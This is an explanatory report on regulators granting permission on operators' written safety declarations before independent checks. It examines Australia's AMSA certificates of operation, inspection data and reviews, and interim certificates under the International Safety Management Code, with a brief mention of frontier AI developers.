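# Approving Operators on Written Safety Assurances Before Independent Verification

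## What it means to approve an operator before checking its safety claims

An Australian company that wants to run a ferry or tour boat states in writing that each vessel has a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for identifying and controlling operating risks. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), the national regulator, can grant the company a certificate of operation based on this statement and examine the system later.

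The company's statement is a written assurance, meaning an operator's signed statement to a regulator that it meets a safety requirement. If no outside party has confirmed the statement, the operator is self-attesting, or vouching for its own safety. Independent verification is a check of the assurance against evidence by someone the operator does not control. A regulator that grants permission first and arranges this check afterwards practises approval before verification. This happens with shipping companies as well as Australian boats, since shipping companies can obtain interim certificates before auditors have seen their procedures in full use. Lawmakers now face the choice of whether to allow the same approach for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

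### Where the check falls

In safety regimes of this sort, an operator makes a claim, a regulator gives permission, the operator starts work, and somebody then checks the claim against evidence. If the claim holds up, the permission continues. Otherwise, the regulator suspends or revokes it, or prosecutes the operator.

Some safety claims are much harder to check than others. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for this field, requirements may be detailed or general, and inspectors use professional judgement to decide whether general requirements are met. An inspector can check a claim about the number of life jackets on board by counting them, but two competent inspectors could disagree about whether an operator's procedures reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", the wording of the older Australian order on boats.

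Regimes differ mainly in when an operator's safety claims are independently checked. Approval before verification allows work to begin before the check, while verification before approval requires the check first. Australian railways are closer to the second approach. The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) must approve a company, which the law calls accreditation, before it begins railway operations, and ONRSR says the company has to demonstrate the competence and capacity to manage its safety risks.

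The regimes for trains and boats differ in degree. According to a note in AMSA's *Marine Order 504 (Certificates of operation and operation requirements — national law) 2018* (2018), since repealed, boat operators too had to demonstrate competence and capacity, as well as declare that they had a safety system. Most regimes test some claims early and others late. Where a regime falls between these depends on which claims have been tested by the day the operator starts and which still rest on the operator's word.

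Some regulators set a deadline for the later, fuller check by granting a provisional approval. This carries an expiry date or limits, and it lapses unless the operator passes that check. If no inspector comes, the operator has to stop, whereas an open-ended approval would let it continue. The operator therefore has a reason to make sure the inspection happens. Ordinary renewal can look similar but be a much weaker safeguard, because a regulator may renew a certificate without having tested the claim behind it.

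Some regimes let people start work without any approval, though they may still have legal duties. AMSA says temporary operations, emergency services and unpowered barges may be exempt from holding a certificate. But according to the explanatory statement to AMSA's *Marine Order 504 (Certificates of operation — national law) 2024* (2024), every domestic commercial vessel must have a safety management system as part of its operator's general safety duties. Similarly, many manufacturers test a product, issue a supplier's declaration of conformity, and sell it without prior approval.

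Approving an operator on an untested claim gives the regulator a list of who is operating, a permission it can revoke, and a signed statement it can use to prosecute, none of which it would otherwise have. These do not verify the claim, but they make a later check easier to carry out and enforce. In Australia, for example, giving false information in an application for the certificate was an offence, according to the notes to the 2018 order.

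### Who makes the statement and who tests it

ISO/IEC classify checks by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. A first-party check is one that the operator performs on itself. An audit by a consultant acting on the company's behalf and under its control also counts as first-party. Regulators are second parties, along with purchasers and consumer groups, because they act for the people who use a product or service. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. For safety approvals, it is simpler to distinguish between the operator, the regulator, and outside bodies that are neither.

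A certifier can meet the ISO/IEC definition of independence while depending for its income on the operators it certifies. The definition requires only freedom from another's control or authority, and a separate term, impartiality, covers conflicts of interest. Companies also choose their own certifiers, and ISO advises them to evaluate several before choosing one. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, write that third-party certification may give more confidence because the certifier must decide free of commercial and financial pressure. Whether certifiers meet that requirement in practice is an empirical question.

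A safety statement and the evidence for it can also come from different parties. A manufacturer may sign its own declaration and support it with a report from an independent laboratory, so a "self-declared" claim may rest on a signature alone or on extensive outside testing. Regulators also combine checks by different parties. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing of children's products, then uses its own market surveillance, penalties and recalls. The Federal Communications Commission approves private bodies to certify radio transmitters and requires the same bodies to take samples from suppliers or the market afterwards and report their findings. These bodies therefore do the checking both before and after approval, while the regulator oversees their work.

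### Accreditation, certification and licensing

Statutes use the terms *certification*, *accreditation* and *licensing* loosely, which causes trouble in this field. Strictly, certification is an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. An operator cannot certify itself in this sense. StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* lists declaration, testing and inspection as roles a supplier may perform, but limits certification to third parties. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier, laboratory or inspection body is competent to do its work. It does not cover the safety of any particular boat or factory, which the accredited body examines. Licensing is a public authority's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids.

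Certifiers vouch for companies and accreditation bodies vouch for certifiers, but Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies themselves attest that they meet the standard for their own work. Peer assessment, in which staff of similar bodies examine one another, adds some outside scrutiny. Every regime therefore relies on some written assurances, and the disagreement is over how close to the hazard the organizations giving them should be.

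The names regulators give their permissions do not match these meanings well. In Australia, a "certificate" of operation functions as a licence, and so does railway "accreditation". The purpose of accreditation, according to ONRSR's *Notifications of change versus variations of accreditation*, is to attest that an operator has demonstrated its competence and capacity to the regulator. Because the legal label reveals so little about what anyone has checked, "approval" here covers all three wherever the permission allows an operator to start work.

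### Why regulators approve first

Inspectors are scarce. AMSA regulates about 27,000 domestic commercial vessels, from small boats on aquaculture leases to ferries that carry millions of passengers a year, and 66,000 masters and crew. Its certificates last five years. If each vessel had its own, AMSA would handle some 5,400 renewals a year, or more than twenty every working day, in addition to new applications. The real load is lighter because one certificate can cover a fleet and some vessels need none. AMSA calls its approach "trust and verify". It periodically checks operators with compliant vessels, a good record and a safety system, and focuses on operators with poor records, new vessels and operators, and work where an accident would be likely or serious.

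New operators are an uncomfortable item on that list, because the regulator has the least reason to trust a declaration from a company with no history. Targeting relies on past records, which don't exist yet when an operator is first approved.

The shortage extends beyond boats. In a submission on reform of the rail safety law, ONRSR (2026) wrote that it could not take on additional activities with its existing resources. It was commenting on a possible widening of its remit to productivity, and argued that funding must be considered alongside any change in the law. The remark suggests that resources are tight, but it does not show that rail inspections go undone.

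Delay can cost other people money as well as the operator. Suppose a tour boat is ready in spring but the inspector isn't free until autumn. The company loses its season, its crew lose their wages, and if the boat was sound all along, the wait makes nobody safer. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, account for delay in what they call the confidence point, the level of confidence an agency needs after weighing the likelihood and severity of non-conformity against the time and resources needed to prove conformity. They stress that this point can only be estimated, not calculated. To estimate it, they suggest asking, among other things, whether an industry has a documented history of meeting its requirements, whether there are science-based ways to determine conformity, whether liability and penalties deter violations, and how likely a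 recall is. For traded goods, World Trade Organization rules also discourage excessive checks by forbidding members to apply them more strictly than adequate confidence requires, given the risks.

In their primer, the same two authors say that agencies generally accept a supplier's own declaration when the consequences of non-conformity are low, suitable penalties exist, "and/or" there is a way to remove bad products from the market. The "and/or" matters because these conditions are not interchangeable. Low consequences are a reason for leniency on their own, but penalties and removal help only if somebody discovers that the declaration was false, so they depend on the later check and cannot replace it.

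The argument that would survive even a regulator with unlimited staff concerns evidence.

ISO/IEC distinguish validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, from verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true. Before a boat has carried passengers, an inspector can read the emergency plan, test the pumps and question the master. The best evidence of whether a crew follows its procedures is in logbook entries, maintenance records and investigations of near misses, which do not exist yet. A check before approval is therefore partly a judgement of plausibility, however strict the regulator. This is a reason to check again after work begins, but not to skip the first check, because the plan and the pumps can be examined from the start.

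AMSA also justifies relying on operators by arguing that the person with general control of a vessel is in the best position to identify and control its risks, and that prescriptive rules can encourage people to meet the minimum and stop thinking. This is a good case for letting operators design their own safety systems, but a weaker one for taking their word that the systems work, since the person who knows the operation best also has the most to gain from an early start.

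### Exposure before the check

The main worry about approving first is that passengers, crew and neighbours bear the risk before anyone has tested the operator's claim to have it under control. They seldom know this, because a certificate looks the same whether or not an inspector has been aboard. If the claim is false, people may be injured before the later check can end their exposure.

On 27 May 2022, the high-speed vessel *Falls Express*, carrying 25 passengers and two crew, struck rocks in a 7.5-metre-wide gap at Horizontal Falls in Western Australia, injuring several people. The master and the operating company pleaded guilty to safety offences. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported fines of $12,000 and $15,000, a total of $1,000 per person aboard. AMSA's *Guilty pleas and convictions for master and company of Horizontal Falls* draws the lesson that a safety management system is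 only as effective as its implementation. The case shows that an assurance that a system exists does not establish whether the crew use it, which is what passengers care about, and that the penalty may be small relative to the harm. It is not evidence that an earlier inspection would have prevented the crash.

The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), on services in the internal market, allows a member state to require authorisation only where a less restrictive measure would not do, in particular because later inspection "would take place too late to be genuinely effective". The rule concerns whether to require permission at all, but the same reasoning applies to whether checks should come before permission. A missing record can still be put right if an inspector finds it after a month, but if the inspector finds that nobody on board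 knew how to evacuate the boat, an accident may already have happened.

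## The written declaration behind Australia's certificate of operation

A boat operator applying for a certificate of operation in Australia does not have to send its safety management system to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) if it assures AMSA in writing that it has one. AMSA's Marine Order 504 of 2018 set the rules for these applications from July 2018 to May 2025, and a 2024 order with the same number has since replaced it.

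### What the operator signs

Under section 4 of the 2018 order, every application had to include a written declaration that each vessel had a safety management system meeting AMSA's five requirements. The system had to identify the risks to the vessel, the environment and people on or near the vessel. It had to contain procedures to eliminate or minimise those risks so far as was reasonably practicable, and to address the operation requirements for that class of vessel. The operator had to document the system where its users could readily find it, and keep a copy on board if the vessel's size and use allowed. Commercial passenger, non-passenger and fishing vessels could instead follow the international safety management code for ships.

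One signature therefore covered many requirements. The general operation requirements in the 2024 version run to sixteen clauses, each described in AMSA's explanatory statement. They include a risk assessment, crew training, emergency drills, an emergency plan, programmed maintenance, a logbook and a system for reviewing all of these.

Besides the offence of giving false information, an operator with no working system may also be guilty of failing to implement and maintain a safety management system under the national law on these vessels. The second offence is probably more useful to a regulator that checks late, because it does not depend on what the operator wrote. An inspector who finds no working system in the third year does not have to prove what existed when someone signed the form.

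Applying for a certificate requires little paperwork. AMSA's *Application for a certificate of operation (form 504)* requires vessel identifiers, vessel categories, types of operation and a business number. A trust must also attach the pages of its deed that name the trustees, or AMSA will not process the application. The form does not require a copy of the safety management system. AMSA may, but need not, ask for details of the system while it assesses an application, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety Legislation and Costs and Charging* (2023), which a three-person panel conducted.

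### What the regulator must be satisfied of

Under the 2018 order, AMSA had two criteria for issuing a certificate: each vessel that needed a unique identifier, a number that stays with a boat for life, had to have one, and each vessel's operation had to comply with the operation requirements. The applicant also had to demonstrate competence and capacity, and to be a fit and proper person. The law therefore required the operation to comply, and the declaration was evidence that it did.

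The 2024 order, in force since 1 June 2025, keeps the assurance and gives it more weight. It renames the "declaration" a "written statement", which changes little, but AMSA also replaced the requirement that the applicant comply with the operation requirements. The criterion is now that the applicant "has stated in writing" that a complying system is in place. An applicant can meet that criterion by signing, so a new certificate shows only that AMSA has received an assurance about the safety management system. The practical difference may be slight, because the declaration was also the only evidence about the system that the older order required from an applicant. The test of competence and capacity remains.

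In New Zealand, a commercial operator applying for a Maritime Transport Operator Certificate must submit a written operator plan, which sets out how it will run its vessels safely. Under Part 19 of the Maritime Rules, the director of Maritime New Zealand must be satisfied that the plan meets the rules and that the applicant is a fit and proper person before granting the certificate. An Australian company would state that it had such a document and keep it rather than submit it. A regulator cannot tell from a plan whether a crew will follow it, but requiring one would catch an operator that has no plan or has bought a generic one that does not describe its own vessels. Under the Australian procedure, both problems can go unnoticed until an inspector comes aboard.

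### The boat is surveyed, the system usually is not

Australia's national law also requires a certificate of survey, which AMSA issues on a report from an accredited marine surveyor or a recognised organisation (a body approved to survey ships). The report confirms that the vessel meets standards for design, construction, stability and safety equipment. Someone other than the operator has therefore examined a surveyed ferry's hull and life rafts before passengers board, but the assurance about procedures for using the rafts comes from the operator's written declaration.

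Many boats have no survey either. Those under 12 metres that stay in sheltered waters and do nothing especially risky are generally exempt. The Department of Infrastructure's review panel noted that exemption applications for vessels under 12 metres also rely on self-declaration, and it urged AMSA to audit them at random to prevent abuse. Before the national system began in 2013, Queensland did not require any commercial vessel to hold a certificate of survey. Boats already working there could keep their exemption if their owners did not modify them or change how they were used. According to AMSA's submission to the panel, *Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety Legislation* (2022), the exempt boats include some larger passenger vessels and some offshore trawlers.

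The same submission has some evidence on what happens without surveys. AMSA compared inspection results from July 2019 to August 2021 in five areas: fire safety, machinery, radio, structure and watertightness. In each area, boats that had been exempt from survey before 2013 were more likely than any other group to have a deficiency. Boats of the same era that had always needed a survey did about as well as newer ones, and AMSA concluded that periodic surveys are important for keeping vessels up to standard. That seems fair, because age alone does not explain the gap. However, the groups also differ in where they work and what they do, and the deficiencies vary in seriousness, with most of the fire safety ones being overdue servicing of extinguishers.

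The surveyors need checking as well. According to AMSA's *2025 Annual Inspections Report*, it audited 48 accredited marine surveyors in 2025, and 33 of the audits led the surveyor to correct something on a vessel or in their own practice. Only one audit led to a formal step such as a counselling letter or a change to the surveyor's accreditation. Unless AMSA picked the surveyors at random, the results cannot be used to estimate an error rate for surveys in general.

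### Keeping the certificate and losing it

Under the 2018 order, a certificate that stated no expiry date lasted five years. Its conditions were that the safety management system stay in place, the operation continue to comply, and each vessel keep within its permitted waters and the terms of its survey. AMSA also relied on the holder to report changes. The holder had to give written notice at least 14 days before changing the nature of its operations or altering anything that affected a vessel's machinery, stability or watertightness.

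Renewal did not add an independent check. AMSA could renew a certificate that had been in force within the previous two years if the operation still complied and the holder wanted no change to the vessels or the kind of work. The 2024 order applies the same criteria to renewals as to first certificates, so the operator makes the written statement again. Neither order makes renewal conditional on an inspection in the meantime.

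Before AMSA revokes a certificate on its own initiative, it must send the holder a show-cause notice. The holder then has 30 days to give reasons acceptable to AMSA for keeping the certificate. When AMSA suspends a certificate to recover fees, secure repairs or enforce an earlier notice, it need only allow "a reasonable period" for an answer. AMSA also has a separate duty to suspend a certificate where this is necessary for purposes such as protecting human life, and the orders' notes do not attach the same notice requirement to that duty. Inspectors can also detain a vessel or prohibit its use, so they can stop a plainly dangerous boat from operating during the 30 days.

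The 2024 order changed these powers more than it changed the application.

| | 2018 order | 2024 order |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's assurance | Written declaration | Written statement |
| Criterion concerning safety management | The operation complies | The applicant has stated that a complying system is in place |
| Duration | Five years, unless the certificate gives another date | The certificate must give an expiry date; no default term |
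| False information in the application | Not a listed ground for suspension or revocation | Grounds for suspension during an investigation, and for revocation |
| Breach of a condition | Not a listed ground | Grounds for both, including where a breach is likely |
| Longest suspension on AMSA's initiative | 6 months | 24 months |
| Time to answer a revocation notice | 30 days | 30 days |

Until June 2025, AMSA issued certificates on the strength of a declaration but did not list a false declaration as a reason to revoke them. It could still revoke a certificate in the interest of marine safety, because it had issued the certificate in error, or because the holder was not a fit and proper person. The newer wording is more direct, and it lets AMSA suspend a certificate while it finds out whether the statement was true. A regulator that relies on operators' statements should have that power from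 the start.

### How much AMSA verifies

Under its "trust and verify" policy, AMSA checks operators later through risk-based surveillance and audits of their systems. The policy does not commit AMSA to visiting each new certificate holder or set a deadline for a visit. AMSA says the approach "will take time", with a transition in which operators learn to take responsibility for safety outcomes.

Inspectors carried out 2,481 initial inspections of domestic commercial vessels in 2025, up from 2,275 the year before, according to AMSA's annual report. The fleet numbered about 32,000 in April 2023, which makes roughly one inspection a year for every 13 vessels, or one for every nine excluding the 9,000 or so kayaks, sailing boats and similar craft. Passenger vessels received 427 inspections, about one for every five vessels if AMSA's 2022 estimate of their number still holds.

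At the 2025 rate, inspectors would make about 12,400 inspections over the five years a certificate can last. Even if they never boarded the same boat twice, about three-fifths of the fleet would go uninspected, or a little under half if kayaks and sailing boats are excluded. These figures are rough because some vessels need no certificate and one certificate can cover several vessels, but they suggest that many operators can go from one signed statement to the next without a visit from AMSA.

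The inspectors recorded 8,380 deficiencies, or 3.38 per inspection. A deficiency is a condition that the inspector reasonably believes breaches the law. Life-saving appliances accounted for 22% of deficiencies, safety management systems for 20% and fire safety for 14%. In 4.07% of inspections, AMSA detained the vessel or ordered it not to operate until the owner fixed the fault.

Passenger vessels had the highest rate of safety-management deficiencies, at 0.88 per inspection, compared with 0.68 for domestic vessels overall. One inspection can produce several such deficiencies, so this does not mean that 88% of passenger vessels had a faulty system. AMSA says its inspectors deliberately record several to show owners which parts of the system need work. It also warns that this practice is one reason domestic vessels look so much worse than foreign ships, which had 0.13 per inspection.

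The findings most relevant to the declaration are safety-management deficiencies serious enough to stop a boat from operating, which rose from 27 in 2024 to 42 in 2025. AMSA takes this to mean that the problem is more that operators fail to use their systems in planning, drills, maintenance and record-keeping than that they lack written ones. If so, many of these operators could have signed the declaration honestly, because they had a system that met the requirements on paper.

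An inspector can find out whether a crew uses its system only by watching the crew. In 2025, inspectors watched a crew perform an emergency drill or an operational procedure in 122 inspections, about one in twenty. That is about one for every 260 vessels in the fleet. AMSA's *Compliance summary 2024-25* shows that the agency exceeded its own target in the financial year to June 2025, with 124 such inspections against a target of 100.

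AMSA did miss another target by a wide margin. It chooses which boats to inspect using a risk score based on each boat's compliance history, age, construction, operation and certification status. It had planned for the two higher-risk groups to receive 60% of inspections, but they received 40.33%. AMSA acknowledged that it would need to focus more on higher-risk vessels in future. In the same table, it marked its 40% target for lower-risk vessels as met because they had received 59.67%, but this is the same result, since the two shares must add up to 100%. AMSA carried out 2,251 inspections in total, 98% of the planned minimum.

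The missed target weakens the case for "trust and verify", which depends on inspectors spending their limited time where a false or empty assurance would do the most harm. AMSA refined its scoring during 2025 and reports that its targeting improved, so the figures for later years may be better.

### Why the figures cannot show how many declarations are false

Neither the 4.07% detention rate nor the 20% of deficiencies in safety management measures the share of operators who signed an untrue declaration.

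The first difficulty is that AMSA chooses boats to inspect because it expects problems with them. Suppose that a fifth of a fleet is high-risk, and that 30% of those boats and 5% of the rest have an inadequate system. Across the whole fleet, the share is 10%. If 60% of inspections go to high-risk boats, inspectors will find inadequate systems on 20% of the boats they visit. If only 40% do, the figure will be 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a regulator could halve or double the rate of inadequate systems it finds by inspecting different boats, even if no operator changed anything.

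The same difficulty affects trends. In 2025 deficiencies per inspection fell, and AMSA took this as a sign of improved compliance across the domestic fleet. AMSA took a rise in the detention rate as a sign of better targeting. For foreign ships the detention rate fell, and AMSA credited both improved compliance and better targeting. Each explanation may be right, but AMSA was also changing which boats it inspected, and the totals alone cannot separate the effect of that change from changes in the boats themselves.

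AMSA could correct for much of this by publishing results for each priority group together with the number of vessels in it. Analysts could then weight the groups to match the fleet. AMSA already publishes results by risk category for foreign ships, whose detention rate ranges from 6.6% in the highest-risk category to 3.1% in the lowest. The 2025 report has no such breakdown for domestic vessels.

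Weighting would not remove the second difficulty, which is that a deficiency is not the same as a false declaration. An operator may have had a sound system when it applied and let it decay. Its crew may ignore a good manual, or it may have sincerely but wrongly believed that its manual met the order. An out-of-date logbook in 2025 is weak evidence about a form signed in 2022. Inspections can also miss deficiencies, because an inspector who looks only at documents may pass a system that nobody uses.

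Measuring how often declarations are false would require a different exercise, in which AMSA drew a random sample of operators soon after issuing their certificates, compared each operator's system with the requirements in force on the day of the statement, and recorded one answer per operator. Even a few hundred such visits would give a usable estimate. Presumably the objection is that they would take inspection time away from boats AMSA has reason to worry about.

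### What two inquiries made of it

The first inquiry, a parliamentary one into AMSA's performance, focused particularly on the death of Damien Mills, who attended a function aboard the Fremantle charter vessel *Ten-Sixty-Six* in October 2014, according to the Australian Government's response. The Senate Rural and Regional Affairs and Transport Legislation Committee's *Performance of the Australian Maritime Safety Authority* (2020) dealt with headcounts on board, the investigation and the scope for prosecution. A headcount is an example of a procedure that an operator can write down but a crew can neglect. However, the case does not test the 2018 order, because Mills died almost four years before the order began, when state agencies still delivered the national scheme.

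Three of the committee's four recommendations were for changes to the law that would make breaches easier to prosecute, and the fourth was for an independent review of the whole law, according to the International Institute of Marine Surveying's *IIMS advocacy acknowledged by Australian Senate*. The institute, a professional body for surveyors, had complained to the committee of excessive red tape, unsafe survey standards and too little government attention to how operators develop and use safety management systems. It reports that the committee widely agreed. Surveyors have an interest in how much surveying the law requires, but the complaint about safety management is consistent with AMSA's later finding that systems fail in daily use.

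The government supported all four recommendations and commissioned the review. In September 2023, the panel reported that requiring every vessel to have certificates of survey and of operation was "unnecessary to achieve safety outcomes", nearly the opposite of the view that AMSA should examine every system in advance. A tourism business with a fleet of canoes falls under the same rule as a ferry company, so AMSA has to exempt it. By April 2023, 27 general exemptions were in force, and AMSA had issued 1,336 specific ones since July 2018. The panel thought this confused operators and diverted AMSA's limited resources to low-risk work.

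Its remedy was to end the universal requirement and let regulations specify which types of vessel need a certificate. Owners of less risky boats would still have general safety duties, and AMSA would publish codes of practice that courts could use as evidence of what a careful operator knows. AMSA would concentrate on riskier vessels, with a single safety certificate covering both the boat and its operation. AMSA could also let accredited surveyors and recognised organisations issue certificates, so a private body would give the approval instead of the regulator.

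AMSA had asked for something similar. Its submission called the value of a separate certificate of operation "questionable" for many vessels, particularly those that already have a certificate of survey, because one document could carry all the conditions. This argument addresses duplicated paperwork but not the different evidence behind the two certificates. One rests on a surveyor's report and the other largely on the operator's word. Merging them without changing the evidence would put checked and unchecked claims under one title, making it even harder for a passenger to tell which was which.

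The panel's plan has a drawback that it said little about. If AMSA no longer certifies a low-risk operator, it has no permission to revoke and no signed statement to hold the operator to. That is probably acceptable for a kayak business. A statement that nobody is likely to check adds little to a legal duty that applies anyway, and AMSA could spend the time it saves on processing watching a ferry crew launch a life raft. The change is worthwhile only if AMSA does redirect that time to higher-risk operators, and in 2024-25 it still gave most of its inspections to lower-risk boats. The panel's main recommendation on certificates would reduce the number of operators who need approval, but it would not require anyone to examine a risky operator's safety management system before work begins, so the basis for approval might not change.

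The Department of Infrastructure's panel found that fatalities on these vessels had trended down since AMSA took over full delivery in 2018, and it judged that the national law had probably improved safety. It was cautious about crediting the law with the decline because the numbers are small, the period is short and the industry does not report incidents as well as it should. The law also introduced common standards for equipment and survey over the same years, so the trend does not show whether issuing certificates on a declaration has made vessels safer.

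The panel found that the fines courts can impose for breaches of the general safety duties are too low to deter effectively and undermine AMSA as a regulator. It recommended bringing them into line with work health and safety law. The general safety duties include maintaining a safety management system, so these low fines are also the penalty that is supposed to keep operators honest in statements no one has checked.

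AMSA has since moved part of the way by itself. Its 2024 order creates a category of "lower complexity vessel", broadly a boat under 7.5 metres that is not a passenger vessel and has none of a list of hazards, such as dangerous cargo or a crane that could upset its stability. A boat classed as a non-passenger vessel must also carry no more than four day passengers. AMSA's explanatory statement says the order aims to simplify safety management for smaller operations. Owners of these vessels may leave out some of the required procedures and records. Unless an exemption applies, they still need a certificate and must still sign for a safety management system, but they now vouch for less when they sign.

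## Interim certificates for shipping companies and ships

An auditor reads a new international shipping company's safety procedures before its first voyage, and the company has at most 12 months to pass a full audit. An Australian ferry operator, by contrast, can hold a certificate for years before anyone from the regulator reads its safety procedures.

These rules come from the International Safety Management (ISM) Code. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the code in 1993 after accident investigators found major errors by ships' managers. It became mandatory in July 1998. At first, interim certificates appeared only in the guidelines on applying the code. IMO's resolution *Adoption of Amendments to the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2000) moved them into the code itself, as section 14, from July 2002.

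### One certificate for the company, one for the ship

The company's certificate is called a Document of Compliance. It lasts up to five years, covers only the types of ship it lists, and needs an audit every year to stay valid. The "company" is whoever has taken on responsibility for operating the ship, either the owner or a hired manager.

The ship has its own Safety Management Certificate, which also lasts up to five years, with at least one more audit during that time. An auditor can issue it only after verifying that the company and the people on board follow the approved safety management system. If the company loses its document, every ship that depends on it loses its certificate too.

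The flag state, the country in which the ship is registered, is responsible for issuing both certificates. Flag states may delegate the work to recognised organisations, usually classification societies, which are private bodies that set technical standards for ships and survey them. The societies' international association has a common audit procedure, which Luxembourg's maritime authority, the Commissariat aux affaires maritimes, adopted unchanged in *Circular CAM 009/2018* (2018).

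Under that procedure, a newly formed company cannot pass a full audit. The auditor needs objective evidence that the system has been in operation for at least three months, including records of the company's internal audits. For the company's document, the evidence must come from at least one ship of each type the company operates, and for a ship's certificate, it must come from that ship. A new company can produce this evidence only by operating a ship, which it may not do without certificates, so interim certificates allow it to start operating.

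### What an auditor checks before the ship sails

Under section 14, a company can obtain an interim Document of Compliance, valid for up to 12 months, if it is newly established or wants to add a new type of ship. It must have a safety management system that meets certain objectives of the code, and it must show plans to implement a system that meets all of the code's requirements before the interim document expires.

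The first condition is fairly undemanding. Its objectives are that the system should ensure compliance with mandatory rules and take account of relevant codes, guidelines and industry standards. Under the code, companies should also assess all identified risks and keep improving their staff's safety skills, but section 14 does not make these objectives a condition of the interim document. The auditor does review the system's documentation, so a company with no written system should not pass.

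A ship can receive an interim Safety Management Certificate when it is newly built, when it is new to the company operating it, or when it changes flag. This certificate lasts up to six months. Before issuing it, the auditor must verify that:

- the company's document, whether full or interim, is relevant to the ship;
- the safety management system for the ship includes key elements of the code, and the company has already presented it for its own document;
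- the company has planned an internal audit of the ship within three months;
- the master and officers are familiar with the system and the arrangements for putting it into effect;
- the crew have any instructions that are essential before sailing;
- the crew have relevant information about the system in a language they understand.

The auditor probably learns most from the fourth item, because a master who has never opened the manual will struggle to answer questions about it. The third item requires only a plan. In the 2000 version, the company had to have planned "the audit of the ship within three months", and a later amendment inserted the word "internal". The change may only have clarified what the drafters meant, but it leaves no doubt that the company can carry out this audit itself. No outside auditor has to return until the interim certificate is about to expire.

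The auditor also does not need to see the ship operating. The societies' procedure allows an interim audit in dry dock, provided the ship has its full crew. There has also been some pressure to allow remote audits. According to Lloyd's Register's *III 10 Summary Report* (2024), an IMO sub-committee agreed in draft guidance that interim audits of companies should be done in person, with a possible exception for companies adding a ship type.

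An interim certificate requires a limited check, and a full check follows later. Someone outside the company has read the manual and met the officers before the ship sails, which is more than Australia requires for the safety system of a domestic boat. No one has yet tested whether the crew will follow the manual at sea.

### A new company's first year

Suppose that some investors form a company to manage one second-hand bulk carrier, and that both interim certificates start on 1 January.

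| Month | What happens | Certificates in force |
|---|---|---|
| December | An auditor reviews the company's manuals and boards the ship to check the six items | None |
| January | The ship sails and the crew start keeping records of maintenance, drills and near misses | Both interim |
| February | The company audits its own office | Both interim |
| March | The company audits the ship | Both interim |
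| April | With three months of records available, an outside auditor examines the company in full | Company full, ship interim |
| May | An outside auditor examines the ship in full | Both full |
| End of June | The ship's interim certificate would have expired | Both full |
| End of December | The company's interim document would have expired | Both full |

The company has enough records by April and the ship's interim certificate lasts until the end of June, so there are about three months to complete the audits. The company's audit has to come first, because an auditor cannot issue the ship's full certificate while the company's document is still interim. If the company put off its own audit until September, its only ship would have no certificate from July. For a company with one ship, the 12-month limit on the interim document is therefore closer to six months in practice.

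In "special cases", the flag state may extend the ship's interim certificate by up to another six months, which would take the bulk carrier to the end of December. The company's document would expire on the same day, and Section 14 has no similar extension for it. If no one has carried out the full audits by then, the ship has to stop operating.

The full audit covers every element of the code, and the shipboard part must take place under normal operating conditions. The auditor interviews people, watches them work, reads the records and examines the condition of the ship and its equipment. The auditor can then compare what the manual requires with what the crew have been doing for three months. But the auditor checks only a sample, and the societies warn in their procedure against assuming that a ship has no faults because the auditor reported none.

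An auditor who finds a major non-conformity cannot issue a full certificate until the company has dealt with it. A major non-conformity is a serious threat to people, the ship or the environment, or a failure to apply one of the code's requirements effectively and systematically. Lesser faults do not delay the certificate if the company agrees to correct them within three months. The auditor can wait until the next scheduled audit to check that the corrections worked, and a ship's next audit may be almost three years away.

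### How the interim period can start again

The time limits apply to each certificate, and a ship can have several in succession. Suppose the owner of the bulk carrier changes the ship's flag in May, before its full audit. The new flag state can issue another interim certificate, valid until November. The company's document still expires in December, because a change of flag is not grounds for a new one. But if the owner then hands the ship to another newly formed company, that company can obtain an interim document for itself and an interim certificate for the ship. Under the societies' procedure, a ship also needs another interim audit if it changes type or has been out of service for more than six months.

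Section 14 does not limit how many interim certificates a ship may have in a row. If the flag state granted an extension each time, an owner could avoid a full audit indefinitely by moving the ship to a new company once a year.

Starting again is well justified when the manager changes, because the new manager brings its own procedures and records from the old system are little evidence of whether the crew can follow them. The justification is much weaker when only the flag changes and the same crew keep using largely the same manual.

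The classification societies restrict some other ways of obtaining or prolonging interim certification. A company whose document of compliance has been withdrawn cannot get an interim one, and a ship that lost its certificate because of a major non-conformity cannot get an interim certificate. If a ship with an interim certificate moves to one of the association's members from a society outside its quality scheme, and is not ready for a full audit, the new interim certificate keeps the old expiry date. Applying the same rule to changes of flag would remove much of the problem, but the Commissariat aux affaires maritimes circular requires a new interim audit and certificate when a ship changes flag. Flag states can also give the societies different instructions.

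Nobody appears to have published a count of ships with repeated interim certificates, so it is hard to know how common they are. An obvious place to look is the "dark fleet" of tankers that carry Iranian, Venezuelan and Russian oil despite sanctions. Most of these tankers are more than 15 years old and do not meet international safety and pollution standards, according to a presentation by Beckman (2024). The Centre for International Law's *CIL Guide to Tracking Dark Fleet* (2025) adds that their owners often have no liability insurance for oil pollution. Lin (2025) reports in *Skuld CEO worried about shadow fleet's lack of insurance cover* that the chief executive of Skuld, a Norwegian ship insurer, has called for action over the fleet, which includes hundreds of tankers without proper insurance or maintenance.

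Some of these ships change flag often. The Global Maritime Forum's *Strengthening maritime governance* describes two tankers that had recently changed their names and flags when they got into difficulty in the Bay of Gibraltar, within hours of each other, in February 2023. Under section 14, a genuine change of flag would have allowed each a new interim certificate. This does not show that either tanker had one, or that their owners changed flag to avoid an audit.

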